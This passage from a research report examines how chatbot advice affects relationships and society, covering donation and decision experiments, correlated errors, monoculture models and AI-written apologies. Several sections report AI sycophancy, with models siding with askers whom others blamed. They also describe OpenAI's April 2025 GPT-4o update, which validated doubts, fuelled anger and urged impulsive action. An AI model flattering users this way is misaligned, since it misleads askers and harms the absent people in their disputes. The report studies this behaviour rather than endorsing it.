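| Average donation | £25.80 | £28.30 | £30.40 |
| Conversations in which the adviser affirmed the person's actions | 87% | 47% | – |
| Average amount suggested, when the adviser named one | £36.70 | £35.90 | – |

People rated the chatbot much more rational and trustworthy than the human advisers, and its advice much more convincing, by about 0.9 standard deviations in each case. Yet donations did not differ significantly between the three groups.

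Maier and colleagues suggest that the chatbot accommodated the people it advised. When they asked the model how to split the money outside a conversation, it gave all £97 to charity in each of 20 attempts. In conversation it suggested £36.70 on average, almost the same as the human advisers. The human advisers came from the same population as the people they advised, so naturally they had similar ideas about a reasonable gift. The model apparently adjusted to what each person said. If someone planned to give £30, for example, it might have called that generous and helped them feel settled about it.

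This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it directly. Another experiment could have people open with randomly chosen amounts and check whether the chatbot's suggestions followed those amounts. If the explanation is right, testing a model on its own is a poor way to predict its effect on society. A model that recommends leaving in every test case might still tell most real users to do what they were already going to do.

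The experiment was also too small to rule out an effect that would matter across a population. The chatbot group gave £4.60 less on average than the group without advice. Allowing for chance, the true difference could be from about £10 less to £1 more. A £10 reduction would be a third of the average donation without advice. The evidence that advice made no difference is only weak to moderate. A reduction would fit the temporary shift towards personal interests that Rahman and colleagues found after chatbot conversations.

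### A larger experiment in which advice changed choices

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found that talking to a chatbot changed what people chose. Their 1,500 participants each faced ten of 30 decision tasks, which included investing, forecasting the stock market and dividing money with someone else. Participants said which way they were leaning, then made their choice with or without talking to a chatbot first.

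The chatbot was sycophantic, raising 63% more arguments for people's initial leanings than against them. Even so, the gap between the choices of people who leaned in opposite directions was 0.22 standard deviations smaller than without a chatbot. The chatbot also improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations where there was a correct answer. When the researchers instructed it to be more sycophantic, the gap between people's choices was about the same as with no chatbot. Of 249 researchers surveyed about the experiment, 82% had expected the ordinary chatbot to push people further apart.

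This is probably because a flattering adviser can still mention something its user had not considered. That counts against the idea that sycophancy preserves the variety in people's decisions, at least for decisions like these.

The result is compatible with the donation experiment, which compared averages. Suppose two people are inclined to give £10 and £50, and after talking to a chatbot they give £20 and £40. Both have changed their minds, but the average is still £30, so there is homogenization without a shift. The difference in results may also come from the tasks, since Conlon and Schwardmann found clear evidence of convergence in only ten of their 30.

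### How much is a donation like a marriage?

Whether to donate and whether to stay with a husband are both questions without an objectively correct answer. Either decision can set a person's own interests against someone else's, and an obliging adviser can supply reasons for doing what is convenient. Because the donation involves money, it is also more than a statement of opinion.

But deciding whether to leave a partner differs greatly from deciding whether to donate, in ways that could make a chatbot's influence weaker or stronger. The donation decision took a few minutes and involved money that participants had not yet won. Someone who has spent two years thinking about leaving her husband has probably heard most of the arguments, so one more conversation might change very little. But she may return to the chatbot every night for a month, and its influence could build up. She may also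 ask on the night when she is closest to leaving, when a small push could decide the matter.

The chatbot also has less information about a marriage than it had about the economic tasks. It can give the price of a mosquito net without the user's help, but nearly all its information about a husband comes from his wife. It may therefore have fewer new facts to offer her and less basis for questioning her view. The husband will also respond to what she does, whereas a charity only receives the money. Cheng and colleagues found that affirming answers made people less willing to repair a quarrel, an effect that a donation experiment could not have detected.

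### From following advice to changing a society

A simple formula extends the idea of the counterfactual adviser from one asker to a whole society:

*Effect on society = number of people advised × average change in conduct compared with what they would have done after the counterfactual adviser's answer*

This formula does not include the share of people who say they followed the advice, because someone who followed a chatbot's advice might have gotten the same advice elsewhere, such as from a brother.

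An imaginary country has 50 million adults and a million break-ups a year. If about a tenth of the adults use chatbots for emotional support, as in the earlier estimate for Britain, that is 5 million people. If a fifth of those users ask during the year whether to leave a partner, that is a million people. The table shows what would happen to them under two sets of assumptions, all of which are guesses.

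| | Low assumption | High assumption |
|---|---|---|
| People who ask | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Hear something different from what the counterfactual adviser would have said | 10%, or 100,000 | 40%, or 400,000 |
| Of these, stay or leave when they would otherwise have done the opposite | 10%, or 10,000 | 50%, or 200,000 |
| Split between the two directions | 55% to 45% | 70% to 30% |
| Net change in break-ups | 1,000 | 80,000 |
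| Compared with a million break-ups a year | 0.1% | 8% |

Nobody would notice the change in national statistics under the low assumption, but it would be hard to miss under the high one, although researchers might still struggle to trace it to chatbots. The net change could be towards more break-ups or fewer. It also leaves out most of the people affected, because most of their changes cancel out in the total. Under the high assumption, 200,000 people stay or leave because of what a chatbot told them.

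Existing evidence is not enough to tell which column is closer to the truth. If chatbots mostly accommodate their users, as Maier and colleagues suggest, the low column is more likely to be closer. But Conlon and Schwardmann's results are a reason not to assume the effect is close to zero. Neither experiment involved months of conversations about someone the participant loved.

The row about the counterfactual adviser is especially uncertain, because the same answer can have opposite effects on different people. A chatbot might suggest a month's trial separation to two women. One would otherwise have asked her sister, who would have told her to leave for good that night. The other would have asked nobody and stayed. The suggestion makes the first woman less likely to end the relationship immediately, but makes the second more likely to leave.

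The alternatives to a chatbot's advice may change as people get used to asking chatbots. After five days of conversations about relationships, participants in the trial by Akbulut and colleagues were more comfortable asking a chatbot for advice than asking friends, acquaintances or experts. If many people come to feel this way, the realistic alternative to one chatbot's answer will often be another chatbot's answer. Comparing a chatbot's advice with friends' advice would then be less useful for measuring the effect of any one system, and the differences between possible answer policies would matter more. In the invented country, a revision that led 1% of those asking to act differently would change 10,000 people's decisions a year. Actual chatbots can have far more users than that country has adults. ChatGPT had 900 million a week by February 2026.

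## Errors that everyone receives at once

When a company makes a mistake in revising an answer policy, everyone who asks a question the policy covers gets the same wrong answer. This is called a correlated error. Relationship questions rarely have an agreed right answer, so "error" here means the gap between what an asker hears and what a sensible adviser would have said after hearing both sides.

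### What makes errors correlated

Suppose 1,000 people each ask whether to forgive a friend over an unpaid loan, and any adviser has a 20% chance of answering wrongly. If they ask 1,000 separate friends, about 200 will hear a wrong answer, and the number will almost always be between 175 and 225. If they all ask one system that applies the same rule to everyone, there is a 20% chance that the rule is wrong and all 1,000 hear a wrong answer, and an 80% chance that nobody does. The expected number of wrong answers is 200 in both cases.

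The error rate is the share of answers that are wrong, which is 20% in this example. Bias is a tendency to err in one direction, as when nearly all the wrong answers are too hard on the friend who borrowed the money. Errors are correlated if a wrong answer to one asker makes a wrong answer to the next more likely. If a thousand people each slightly favor whichever friend asks them for advice, their advice is biased even if their other errors are unrelated.

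A standard formula gives the effect of correlation in a large population. Suppose N people receive advice whose errors average zero and have standard deviation s, and any two people's errors have correlation r. Then:

*Variance of the average error = s²[r + (1 − r)/N]*

The derivation starts with the sum of the N errors. The variance of this sum contains s² once for each person and rs² once for each of the N(N − 1) ordered pairs of people. Dividing it by N² gives the formula. As the population grows, the formula's second term shrinks towards zero, but the first stays at r.

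For example, suppose the advice would have each person leave a partner some number of months too early or too late, and this error has a standard deviation s of one month. If a million people ask and their errors are independent (r = 0), the average error has a standard deviation of 0.001 months, which is less than an hour. If the correlation r between errors is 0.1, the standard deviation of the average is about 0.32 months, or nearly ten days. The average over a million people then varies as much as the average of ten independent errors.

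Even before chatbots, the errors in friends' advice were probably correlated, because friends in the same town had heard the same sermons and read the same magazines. No known study has measured r for relationship advice, whether from friends or from chatbots. The formula covers only the scatter of errors around their average, so any bias in the advice remains whatever the values of r and N.

### When correlation adds harm

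Correlation changes the direction and timing of mistakes and who bears them, but not their expected number. If 200 people needlessly fall out with a friend and suffer similar losses, the total loss is the same whether this happens in one week or over a year. Correlation therefore adds harm only where harm grows faster than the number of mistakes, or where the same people bear the mistakes each time.

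Bad advice can do more harm when it reaches many couples at once, because help is limited. Suppose a town's counselling service can see 30 new couples a week, and bad advice sends 100 couples into a crisis. If 20 couples come each week for five weeks, the service can see them all. If all 100 come in the same week, 70 have to wait or go without.

A system's errors can also fall repeatedly on the same people. Suppose each person asks for advice on five problems over ten years, with a 20% chance of a wrong answer each time. If the errors are independent, about one person in 3,000 gets five wrong answers. But a system might give the same fifth of its users wrong answers every time, perhaps because they live in a kind of family that its training text rarely describes. Those people would get five wrong answers and everyone else would get none, although the average would still be one per person.

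These errors may also harm the same third party repeatedly. If a woman takes every quarrel with her husband to a chatbot that tends to favour her, he is at a disadvantage every time. If she asked several friends over the years instead, some would probably take his side.

### Eleven models that lean towards the asker

Sycophancy is the best-documented error of this kind. It leads the system to understate each asker's share of the blame, so two spouses who ask about the same quarrel may each hear that they behaved reasonably. It therefore doesn't push everyone towards leaving or everyone towards staying. A steady tendency to understate the asker's blame is a bias, and a sudden increase in that tendency is a correlated error.

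Cheng and colleagues measured how far eleven models lean toward the user's side, using 3,027 open-ended requests for advice, 6,560 statements describing actions that could do harm, and 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and voters decide whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose only posts where the voters had decided against the poster.

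The paper's headline result is that the models affirmed askers' actions 49% more often than humans did. This figure seems to be the average of the differences on the three sets (48, 51 and 47), which are in percentage points. On the open-ended questions, human advisers affirmed the asker 39% of the time, so the models' average was about 87%, more than twice as high. In a chart from the paper, reproduced by the technology news site The Decoder, the least affirming model was 38 points above the human rate and the most affirming was 55 points above.

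The percentages cover only answers that clearly approved or disapproved of what the asker had done. For the open-ended questions, that was a median of 885 out of 3,027 answers per model. Some of the approval was deserved, since someone who asks whether it was all right to leave a violent partner should be told "yes".

The r/AmITheAsshole posts address that problem, because voters had already judged the asker to be in the wrong. The models still affirmed the asker's actions in 51% of cases. This is weaker evidence of sycophancy than it looks, since random answers would score 50%. To separate sycophancy from bad judgement, we would also need to know how often the models sided with askers whom the voters had supported. The open-ended questions provide better evidence of a bias towards affirmation, because the models' rate on them was far above both the human rate and 50%. The models approved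 47% of the potentially harmful statements, which included a plan to paste a former supervisor's signature onto some work.

Another objection, from Maier and colleagues, is that the human baseline came mostly from Reddit, where arguing is normal. They cite *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026), which used seven datasets of people's choices between two answers to look for the features that predict what they prefer. Reddit users favoured answers that were critical and stressed bad consequences, while people in another dataset marked such answers down. If Reddit rewards harshness, its commenters will affirm askers less often than an ordinary friend would.

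This objection affects the size of the gap more than its existence. Cheng and colleagues got similar results when they replaced Reddit's verdicts with those of paid online workers. Maier and colleagues, whose human advisers were not from Reddit, also found that the chatbot affirmed people much more often. However, neither study compared chatbots with the asker's close friends or family, who may be more partisan than strangers.

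### What affirmation does to a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from r/AmITheAsshole. Voters had blamed the original poster in each dispute, but GPT-4o had not. Participants read an answer that either affirmed what they had done or said they were wrong. In the third experiment, people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it over eight turns with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to either approve or disapprove of their behaviour.

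| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or machine-like tone | 804 | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined dispute, answer labelled as human or AI | 801 | +43% | −21% |
| Own past dispute, live chat | 800 | +25% | −10% |

The percentages compare people who received affirmation with people who received disapproval. Willingness to repair includes apologising, trying to improve the situation and changing one's own behaviour. In the letters that participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had received disapproval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those the AI had affirmed. The AI also mentioned the other person's point of view less often in its affirming answers, which might explain part of the effect.

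Neither the tone of the answer nor its label made a detectable difference to these results. Participants trusted an answer less if they believed an AI had written it, but it influenced them just as much. A notice reminding users that they are talking to a machine would therefore probably not help.

The effects were smallest when people discussed their own lives. In the live chat, affirmation made people feel more in the right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and less willing to repair the relationship, by half a point. People know much more about their own quarrels than about a stranger's, so one conversation is a smaller part of what they have to go on. It is also less clear that these changes were errors. In the imagined disputes, voters had already blamed the person the participants were playing. Nobody had judged the real disputes, and some participants may have been right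 not to apologise.

The experiments also had no neutral group. Suppose affirmation lowers someone's willingness to apologise from 5 to 4.75, and disapproval raises it to 5.25. The gap between the groups is half a point, but affirmation accounts for only half of it. Conlon and Schwardmann make the related criticism that the comparison does not show how people would have behaved without talking to an AI. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge the lack of a neutral group and explain that people often took "neutral" answers as quiet approval.

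Ibrahim and colleagues, a team that includes Cheng, compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one in an experiment with 1,099 people, to test whether discussing a conflict with the sycophantic one gives people a worse opinion of the other person. After one conversation, those who had used the sycophantic chatbot did not blame the other person more than those who had used the neutral one, and they were no less able to take the other person's perspective. If the researchers split participants evenly between these two chatbots, the experiment would usually have detected a difference of about 0.17 standard deviations or more, so a large effect is unlikely.

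The findings are compatible, because a man can feel more justified about missing his sister's birthday without thinking any worse of her. If people do hear neutrality as approval, an affirming chatbot and a neutral one may both leave them less inclined to apologise than a friend would by telling them they behaved badly. Much then depends on whom people would have asked instead of the chatbot, and sycophancy probably makes the most difference to those who would have asked someone willing to criticise them.

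Suppose chatbots affirm 48 in every 100 people whom a human adviser would have criticised, and each of them loses half a point of willingness to repair on a seven-point scale, as in the live chat. By this rough calculation, the average asker would lose about a quarter of a point. That is probably an overestimate if friends are more supportive than Reddit, and an underestimate if the effect builds up over many conversations.

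Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that small effects on individuals could add up to something meaningful across hundreds of millions of users. An average effect of a quarter of a point stays the same whether a thousand people ask or a hundred million. But errors that all favour the asker would not cancel out in a large population, whereas random errors of that size would.

It is also uncertain how much of this affects what people do. Cheng and colleagues measured intentions and letters, but did not follow participants to see who apologised. Conlon and Schwardmann's sycophantic chatbot made people's choices more similar, especially among those who used AI at least weekly, but their tasks were mostly economic and none involved a quarrel.

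### How often Claude is sycophantic

In the same study that counted requests for personal guidance, Anthropic looked for sycophancy in real conversations. It used an automatic classifier to assess whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas only as much as they deserved, and spoke frankly. It found sycophantic behaviour in 9% of all guidance conversations and in 25% of those about relationships. Only spirituality had a higher rate, at 38%, but far fewer people asked about it. In typical cases, Claude agreed that an absent person was in the wrong after hearing one side, or helped someone read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness.

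The 25% figure is much lower than the 87% implied by Cheng and colleagues' results, mainly because the two studies counted different things. Cheng and colleagues counted any clear approval, deserved or not, while Anthropic tried to count only excessive approval. Anthropic's measure is closer to the meaning of sycophancy, but it requires more judgement. Another Claude model made those judgements, also from only one side's account, and Anthropic's staff checked only a small subset of them by hand. Anthropic also has an interest in how its own product scores, although the result it published was unflattering.

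Users objected to Claude's answers in 21% of relationship conversations, compared with an average of 15% in other areas. Across all subjects, Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations where the user pushed back and 9% of those where nobody did. Anthropic presents pushback as one of two things that stood out behind the high rate of sycophancy in relationship conversations, but it can explain only a little of that rate. If the rates of 18% and 9% applied everywhere, six extra percentage points of pushback would add about half a point of sycophancy, and the gap between relationships and the overall average is 16 points. Something else about these conversations must matter more, and one-sided accounts, which Anthropic also mentions, are a likely cause.

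In *Sweet Talkers*, Choi, Hao and colleagues (2026) made up 300 romantic problems, wrote each in eight versions, and sent all 2,400 to GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash. The versions were phrased as questions, statements, conditionals or commands, and half assumed that the asker was right. The asker's stance influenced sycophancy more than grammatical form, which had no systematic effect. When then asked "Are you sure?", both models became more likely to accept the asker's premises and moral position, and the shift on the moral position was much larger for GPT-5 Mini than for Gemini.

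The details of that study are shaky, because the researchers limited answers to about 100 tokens and the automatic graders often disagreed with human graders about whether an answer had accepted the asker's premises. If the general pattern is right, though, people who sound surer of themselves get more of the error. A woman who writes "I was obviously right to walk out" will get more of it than one who writes "I might have overreacted". People who are sure of themselves in one quarrel are often sure of themselves in the next, so their partners would bear the error repeatedly.

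Anthropic trained Claude on artificial scenarios that imitated the ways users put pressure on it. To test the results, its researchers had newer models continue real conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic. This is a harder test than starting a new conversation, because Claude tends to stay consistent within a conversation. On relationship questions, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6, and sycophancy also fell in other areas.

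Anthropic says it cannot tell how much of the improvement came from the new training data, because the models also differed in many other ways. The test also doesn't measure the failure rate in ordinary use, because it includes only conversations that had already gone wrong. If some of those conversations were with Opus 4.6, the comparison was somewhat biased against that model.

Still, Anthropic achieved that fall just by training and releasing a model. Halving the number of friends who reflexively take the asker's side would be harder, because someone would have to change the habits of millions of people.

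### One update, 500 million users

A release can also make things worse. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version tried to please users not only by flattering them but also by validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. Any of these could do damage during a quarrel.

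The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The ratings probably contributed, since people tend to reward agreement. They come only from the user, not from the partner, friend or mother the conversation is about.

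OpenAI had tested the update before release. The automatic evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead because users had responded well. Asking more users whether they liked the update would not have exposed the problem, because their approval was part of the problem.

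By Sunday, OpenAI had decided that the behaviour was unacceptable. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced the problem, and on Monday it began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter OpenAI statement about the same episode.

The lower estimate at the start of this report was 25 million relationship questions a week, when ChatGPT had 700 million users. Scaled down to the smaller user base at the time of the update, that is about 8 million questions in the three days between the release and the first fix, if most of them went to GPT-4o. Nobody outside OpenAI knows what the answers were or what people did about them. The company has published no estimate of the effect on users' relationships, and one would be hard to make because almost everyone got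 the update within about a day. The early test, in which only some users had the new version, would have provided a better comparison.

A single source can therefore spread a mistake to everyone at once and correct it just as widely, which nobody can do for bad advice from a million different friends. The correction applies only to future answers, however. OpenAI's return to an older model on the Tuesday could not undo a furious message that someone had sent his brother on the Saturday.

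How quickly an error is corrected also depends on how soon someone notices it. People noticed the April update because it was sudden and extreme, and they could compare it with the ChatGPT of the week before. They have no such comparison for a bias that has been there from the start. The version of GPT-4o that Cheng and colleagues used in their experiments dated from November 2024, before the faulty update, and it already sided with people whom Reddit's voters blamed. Restoring an earlier version reversed the sudden increase in this bias but didn't remove the bias that existed before the update.

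Some kinds of sycophancy may also be easier to remove than others. *ELEPHANT* (2025), an earlier benchmark from the same research group, found that rewording a model's instructions generally reduced emotional validation and excessive politeness. It worked less well when an asker needed to hear that their situation had to change, because the model often still did not recommend a change. Rewording instructions might therefore make a chatbot sound less flattering without making it much more likely to give unwelcome advice.

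OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy to its release process and promised to block a launch over problems with a model's behaviour, even when users rate the model highly. It also wrote that it had not fully recognised how many people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had been less common a year earlier.

### Does it help to have several providers?

If users were divided among several companies, a faulty update from one company would reach only that company's users. The protection this gives depends on how evenly users are divided and whether the companies make the same mistakes.

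The formula can include both. For a large population, r becomes the average correlation between the errors that two randomly chosen askers receive. The table uses invented correlations of 0.1 for two people who use the same provider and either 0 or 0.06 for two people who use different providers. It gives the standard deviation of the average error, in months, for the earlier example.

| How users are divided | Providers' errors unrelated | Providers' errors correlated (0.06) |
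|---|---|---|
| One provider | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| One with 80%, two with 10% each | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Four with 25% each | 0.16 | 0.26 |

Four equal and unrelated providers would halve the figure. If they share many errors, or if one company has most of the users, having several providers helps much less. ChatGPT's large lead over its rivals in 2025 made the market look more like the middle row than the bottom one.

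In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often different models make the same mistake. They used two public leaderboards that record models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one, with 71 models and about 14,000 questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random choices among the wrong answers would match a third of the time. On the other, with 349 models, the figure was 42%, against 13% for random choice.

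After adjusting for accuracy, models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, by about 2 percentage points on one leaderboard and 7 on the other. More accurate models also had a larger share of their errors in common, even if they came from different companies. As chatbots improve, they may make fewer mistakes but have a larger share of them in common.

Random choice is a low baseline, because some wrong answers are tempting and people who take the same test also tend to choose the same ones. Kim and colleagues did not compare the models with people. Also, 60% agreement is not a correlation of 0.6, so it cannot be used directly in the formula. Finally, quiz questions have correct answers, unlike most questions about a marriage.

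The researchers also simulated a job market, which illustrates how errors can repeatedly affect the same people. Twenty employers each picked a language model at random to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with about 0.3% if the employers had ranked people at random. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable and deserved low rankings from every model, so shared errors account for only part of the difference. But an applicant whom one model underrated could not count on the next model to rank them higher.

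The evidence on sycophancy is more direct. All eleven models that Cheng and colleagues tested tended to favour the asker. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their experiment to 54 other models from eight companies and found that their own chatbot's sycophancy was about average, with no clear trend towards more sycophantic models over time. Dividing users among these companies would do little to reduce a bias that all the models share, but it would limit how many people were affected by a sudden mistake like the April update.

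Competition could reduce the shared lean toward agreement if users preferred franker advisers. In another experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 500 people tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot without knowing which was which, and 55% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. But Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found a chatbot less useful and less enjoyable when the researchers made it more sycophantic than usual. Perhaps people like moderate agreement and find more of it irritating. Companies competing for users would then settle at similar levels of agreement, which would discourage another update like the one in April but preserve the ordinary lean.

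Individuals can also ask a chatbot from a second provider to check the first. With N = 2, the formula shows that averaging the two chatbots' advice reduces the typical error by 29% if their errors are unrelated, but by only 11% if the errors have a correlation of 0.6. Averaging does not reduce a bias that both chatbots share, and their agreement may make the user more confident in it. Someone who wants to know whether she treated her brother unfairly would probably learn more by describing the quarrel again from his side, or by asking someone who knows them both.

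## When rivals or partners get the same advice

Suppose a chatbot tells a man to send his first message on a dating app on Sunday evening, when women receive fewer messages. This is good advice if few other men get it, so a test on a single user would find that it works. But if every man in the city gets the same advice, Sunday evening becomes the busiest time of the week.

Advice to sleep more is just as good however many people follow it, but the value of much relationship advice depends on what rivals are doing, how the recipient interprets a message, or what the other partner has heard.

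### How a better ranking can give worse results

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, studied rivals who can all use the same adviser. In their model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can use its own staff's ranking of the candidates or an algorithm's ranking, which is more accurate but identical for both firms. The firms hire in random order, each taking its highest-ranked candidate who is still available. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under certain conditions, each firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does, yet both would do better on average if neither used it.

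Suppose two families each want a nanny and have the same three applicants, one excellent and two poor. In the Mallows model, one of those in the paper, each pair of applicants in the wrong order divides a ranking's probability by a fixed factor. For this example, I chose a factor of 3 for each family's own judgement and 3.3 for a chatbot. A family's own ranking then puts the excellent nanny first 69% of the time, and the chatbot's does so 72% of the time. The table gives a family's chance of hiring her.

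| | Other family uses its own judgement | Other family uses the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Family uses its own judgement | 47.5% | 46.5% |
| Family uses the chatbot | 49.0% | 46.7% |

Using the chatbot improves a family's chances of hiring the excellent nanny, whatever the other family does. But if both families use it, each has a 46.7% chance, compared with 47.5% if neither does. The chance that either of them hires the nanny falls from 95.0% to 93.4%.

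The loss comes from cases where the first family passes her over. The second family then hires her 84% of the time if it has its own ranking, which gives it a fresh chance to notice her. If it shares the first family's ranking, it hires her only 77% of the time, because it takes the next name on a list that has already proved wrong.

This loss is small, and it disappears if the chatbot is good enough. In this example, both families are better off sharing the chatbot's ranking once it puts the right nanny first about 76% of the time. The losses in Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples are also modest. In one, with three firms and four candidates, the average value of a hire falls from 0.552 to 0.551, and in another the loss is about 4%. Under another standard model of ranking errors, sharing a ranking causes no loss.

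Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026; a different Kleinberg), in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, worked out how large the loss can get. The "price of anarchy" is the ratio of the best total that rivals could achieve by coordinating their choice of advisers to the total in the worst stable outcome when each chooses selfishly. They proved that this ratio is at most 2 for any number of firms and advisers, which they describe as close to optimal. Selfish choices therefore always achieve at least half of the best total. That still allows a large loss, but the example they use to approach the limit is contrived, with a huge number of candidates of whom only two have any value.

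The guarantee also requires that advisers be at least as likely to rank any two candidates correctly as incorrectly. If bias can make an adviser twice as likely to rank them incorrectly as correctly, the guarantee falls from a half to a fifth.

### What carries over to dating

Dating resembles the nanny problem in that most people want a partner to themselves, and a shared mistake can lead everyone to overlook the same person. Suppose many women in a town paste men's profiles into one chatbot and ask who is worth meeting. If the chatbot underrates men who write short profiles and one woman passes over a shy man who wrote little, the next woman probably will too.

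An obvious difference is that the nannies accept whoever asks first. Peng and Garg (2023), in *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, studied a large market in which applicants also have preferences among firms. When each firm judges applicants separately, an applicant needs only one firm to rate her highly. Strong applicants get many chances, so as the number of firms grows, the market hires almost exactly the best people, even if each firm's judgement is poor (provided that extreme errors are rare enough). When all the firms share one estimate and it underrates a strong applicant, every firm rejects her.

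But applicants as a group do better in one respect when firms share an estimate. The number of jobs is fixed, so the same number of people get hired, but anyone with a high estimate gets offers from every firm and can choose her favourite. In dating, the people a chatbot rated highly could choose among many partners, while some of those it underrated would find nobody.

Both models assume that everyone choosing agrees on who is best. Daters agree much less, which reduces competition. A chatbot that learned each user's tastes would give users different rankings, which would remove much of the problem. One that applied a single idea of a good partner to everyone could do more harm than in the hiring models, because it would ignore what makes two particular people compatible. Peng and Garg also expect more harm when firms' needs differ.

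The models also leave out people who would rather be single than settle, and people who change their minds after a few dates. The crowding a chatbot causes depends on how many people use it within one dating pool. Its worldwide number of users is a poor guide, because users in Leeds do not compete with users in Lima.

### Can a chatbot give rivals different advice?

In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can give different answers when rewarded for doing so. They gave 301 Americans and 16 models twelve open-ended requests, such as to name a city or a colour. Some participants only had to give a valid answer, while others were rewarded for matching an unseen partner's answer or for differing from it. The table gives the share of pairs whose answers matched.

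| | Two people | Two copies of one model | Two different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reward for matching or differing | 14% | 58% | 37% |
| Reward for matching | 31% | 72% | 53% |
| Reward for differing | 4% | 27% | 9% |

The models responded to the reward for differing. Their written reasoning often included the right strategy of picking something obscure, but copies of the same model still gave the same answer about a quarter of the time.

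Suppose ten men ask one model where to take a date that nobody else would think of. At a match rate of 27%, each would share his answer with two or three of the other nine on average. If the men thought of places themselves and matched at the human rate, most would share theirs with nobody. If they just asked the model for a good place, without mentioning rivals, the rate in the table's first row would apply, and each would share his answer with about five others.

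Real requests would probably produce more variety than this, because people mention their town, their budget and what their date enjoys. The tests also date from November 2025. Models that reason at length before answering did better: DeepSeek-R1 gave the same answer as its copies only 11% of the time when the task rewarded different answers.

Crowding can also correct itself. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *When Shippers Become Algorithms*, simulated 50 companies that used language models to choose among 20 freight carriers. On the first day, up to 76% of requests went to one carrier. Its prices then rose, and the models began to try other carriers. Dividing the companies among models from three developers made no clear difference, but showing the models how much capacity each carrier had left reduced the concentration by a third. On a dating app, no price rises when many men write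 to the same woman, and the men cannot see how many others have written, so they learn of the crowding mainly by getting no reply.

### What a polished message tells its reader

A thoughtful message is informative partly because it takes effort. *Undermining Mental Proof* (Wojtowicz and DeDeo, 2024) explains this with signalling theory, which studies how actions that take effort can reveal what words alone cannot. Suppose forgiveness is worth 10 to a man who values a friendship and 3 to one who doesn't, and the time and discomfort of writing a good apology amount to 5 on the same scale. Only the first man will write one, so his friend has reason to believe it. If a chatbot reduces the time and discomfort to 1, both men will send a good apology, and the friend can no longer tell them apart. If it reduces them only to 4, the second man still won't send one, so the apology is as informative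 as before.

This would explain why people seem to tolerate a little help. Wojtowicz and DeDeo cite an experiment by Glikson and Asscher in which people found an apology less sincere, and were less likely to forgive, when its writer had relied heavily on AI. Help with spelling and grammar did not have this effect. A Los Angeles student told the Associated Press that AI could be useful for opening lines but would be a "small red flag" later in a conversation.

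A good apology also shows that the offender understands what he did. A chatbot can supply that understanding too, but this is less of a problem. If a man learns from a chatbot why his joke hurt his sister, he now understands it and can truthfully say so when he apologizes.

In *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication*, Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues (2025) asked people to imagine a message from a friend called John. ChatGPT wrote all the messages, but only some were labelled as written with AI help. On a seven-point scale, the label lowered ratings of John's warmth from 5.8 to 4.8 when he apologised and from 5.6 to 4.8 when he said thank you. It made no reliable difference when he boasted or blamed the reader. The researchers conclude that people treat a labelled message, kind or unkind, as weaker evidence of what the sender is like. If people just disliked the use of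 AI, the label should have lowered John's ratings in all four cases.

Most participants thought John had used AI because he needed help with wording, was short of time, or was writing about a delicate subject. *Negative Perceptions of Outsourcing to Artificial Intelligence* (Claessens, Veitch and Everett, 2025) found harsher judgements in six studies with nearly 4,000 British participants. People took the reduced effort as a sign that the person using AI cared less, particularly when the task was social.

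Messages rarely come labelled as AI-written, though. In *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, Zhu and Molnar (2025) showed 647 Americans an email from an imaginary sender, such as a thank-you note from a close friend. People who knew that AI had written it thought much less of the sender, but those told nothing about its origin rated the sender as highly as those who believed a person had written it. Even people warned that it could be either rated the sender as if there were only about a 19% chance that AI had written it. Yet 46% of the participants had used AI to write or edit a message in the previous two weeks.

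So in November 2024, when Zhu and Molnar ran the experiment, an apology from a chatbot would probably have worked about as well as a sincere one. Readers may have become more suspicious since. According to Constructor University's *Love at first prompt* (2026), recent surveys suggest that most dating app users believe they have exchanged messages with an algorithm. All of these experiments also used imaginary senders. Leshchikova, Kuskova and colleagues note in *Two-sided receptivity to conversational AI agents in online dating* (2026) that there is least evidence on how people react to receiving messages from a machine.

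### When readers catch on

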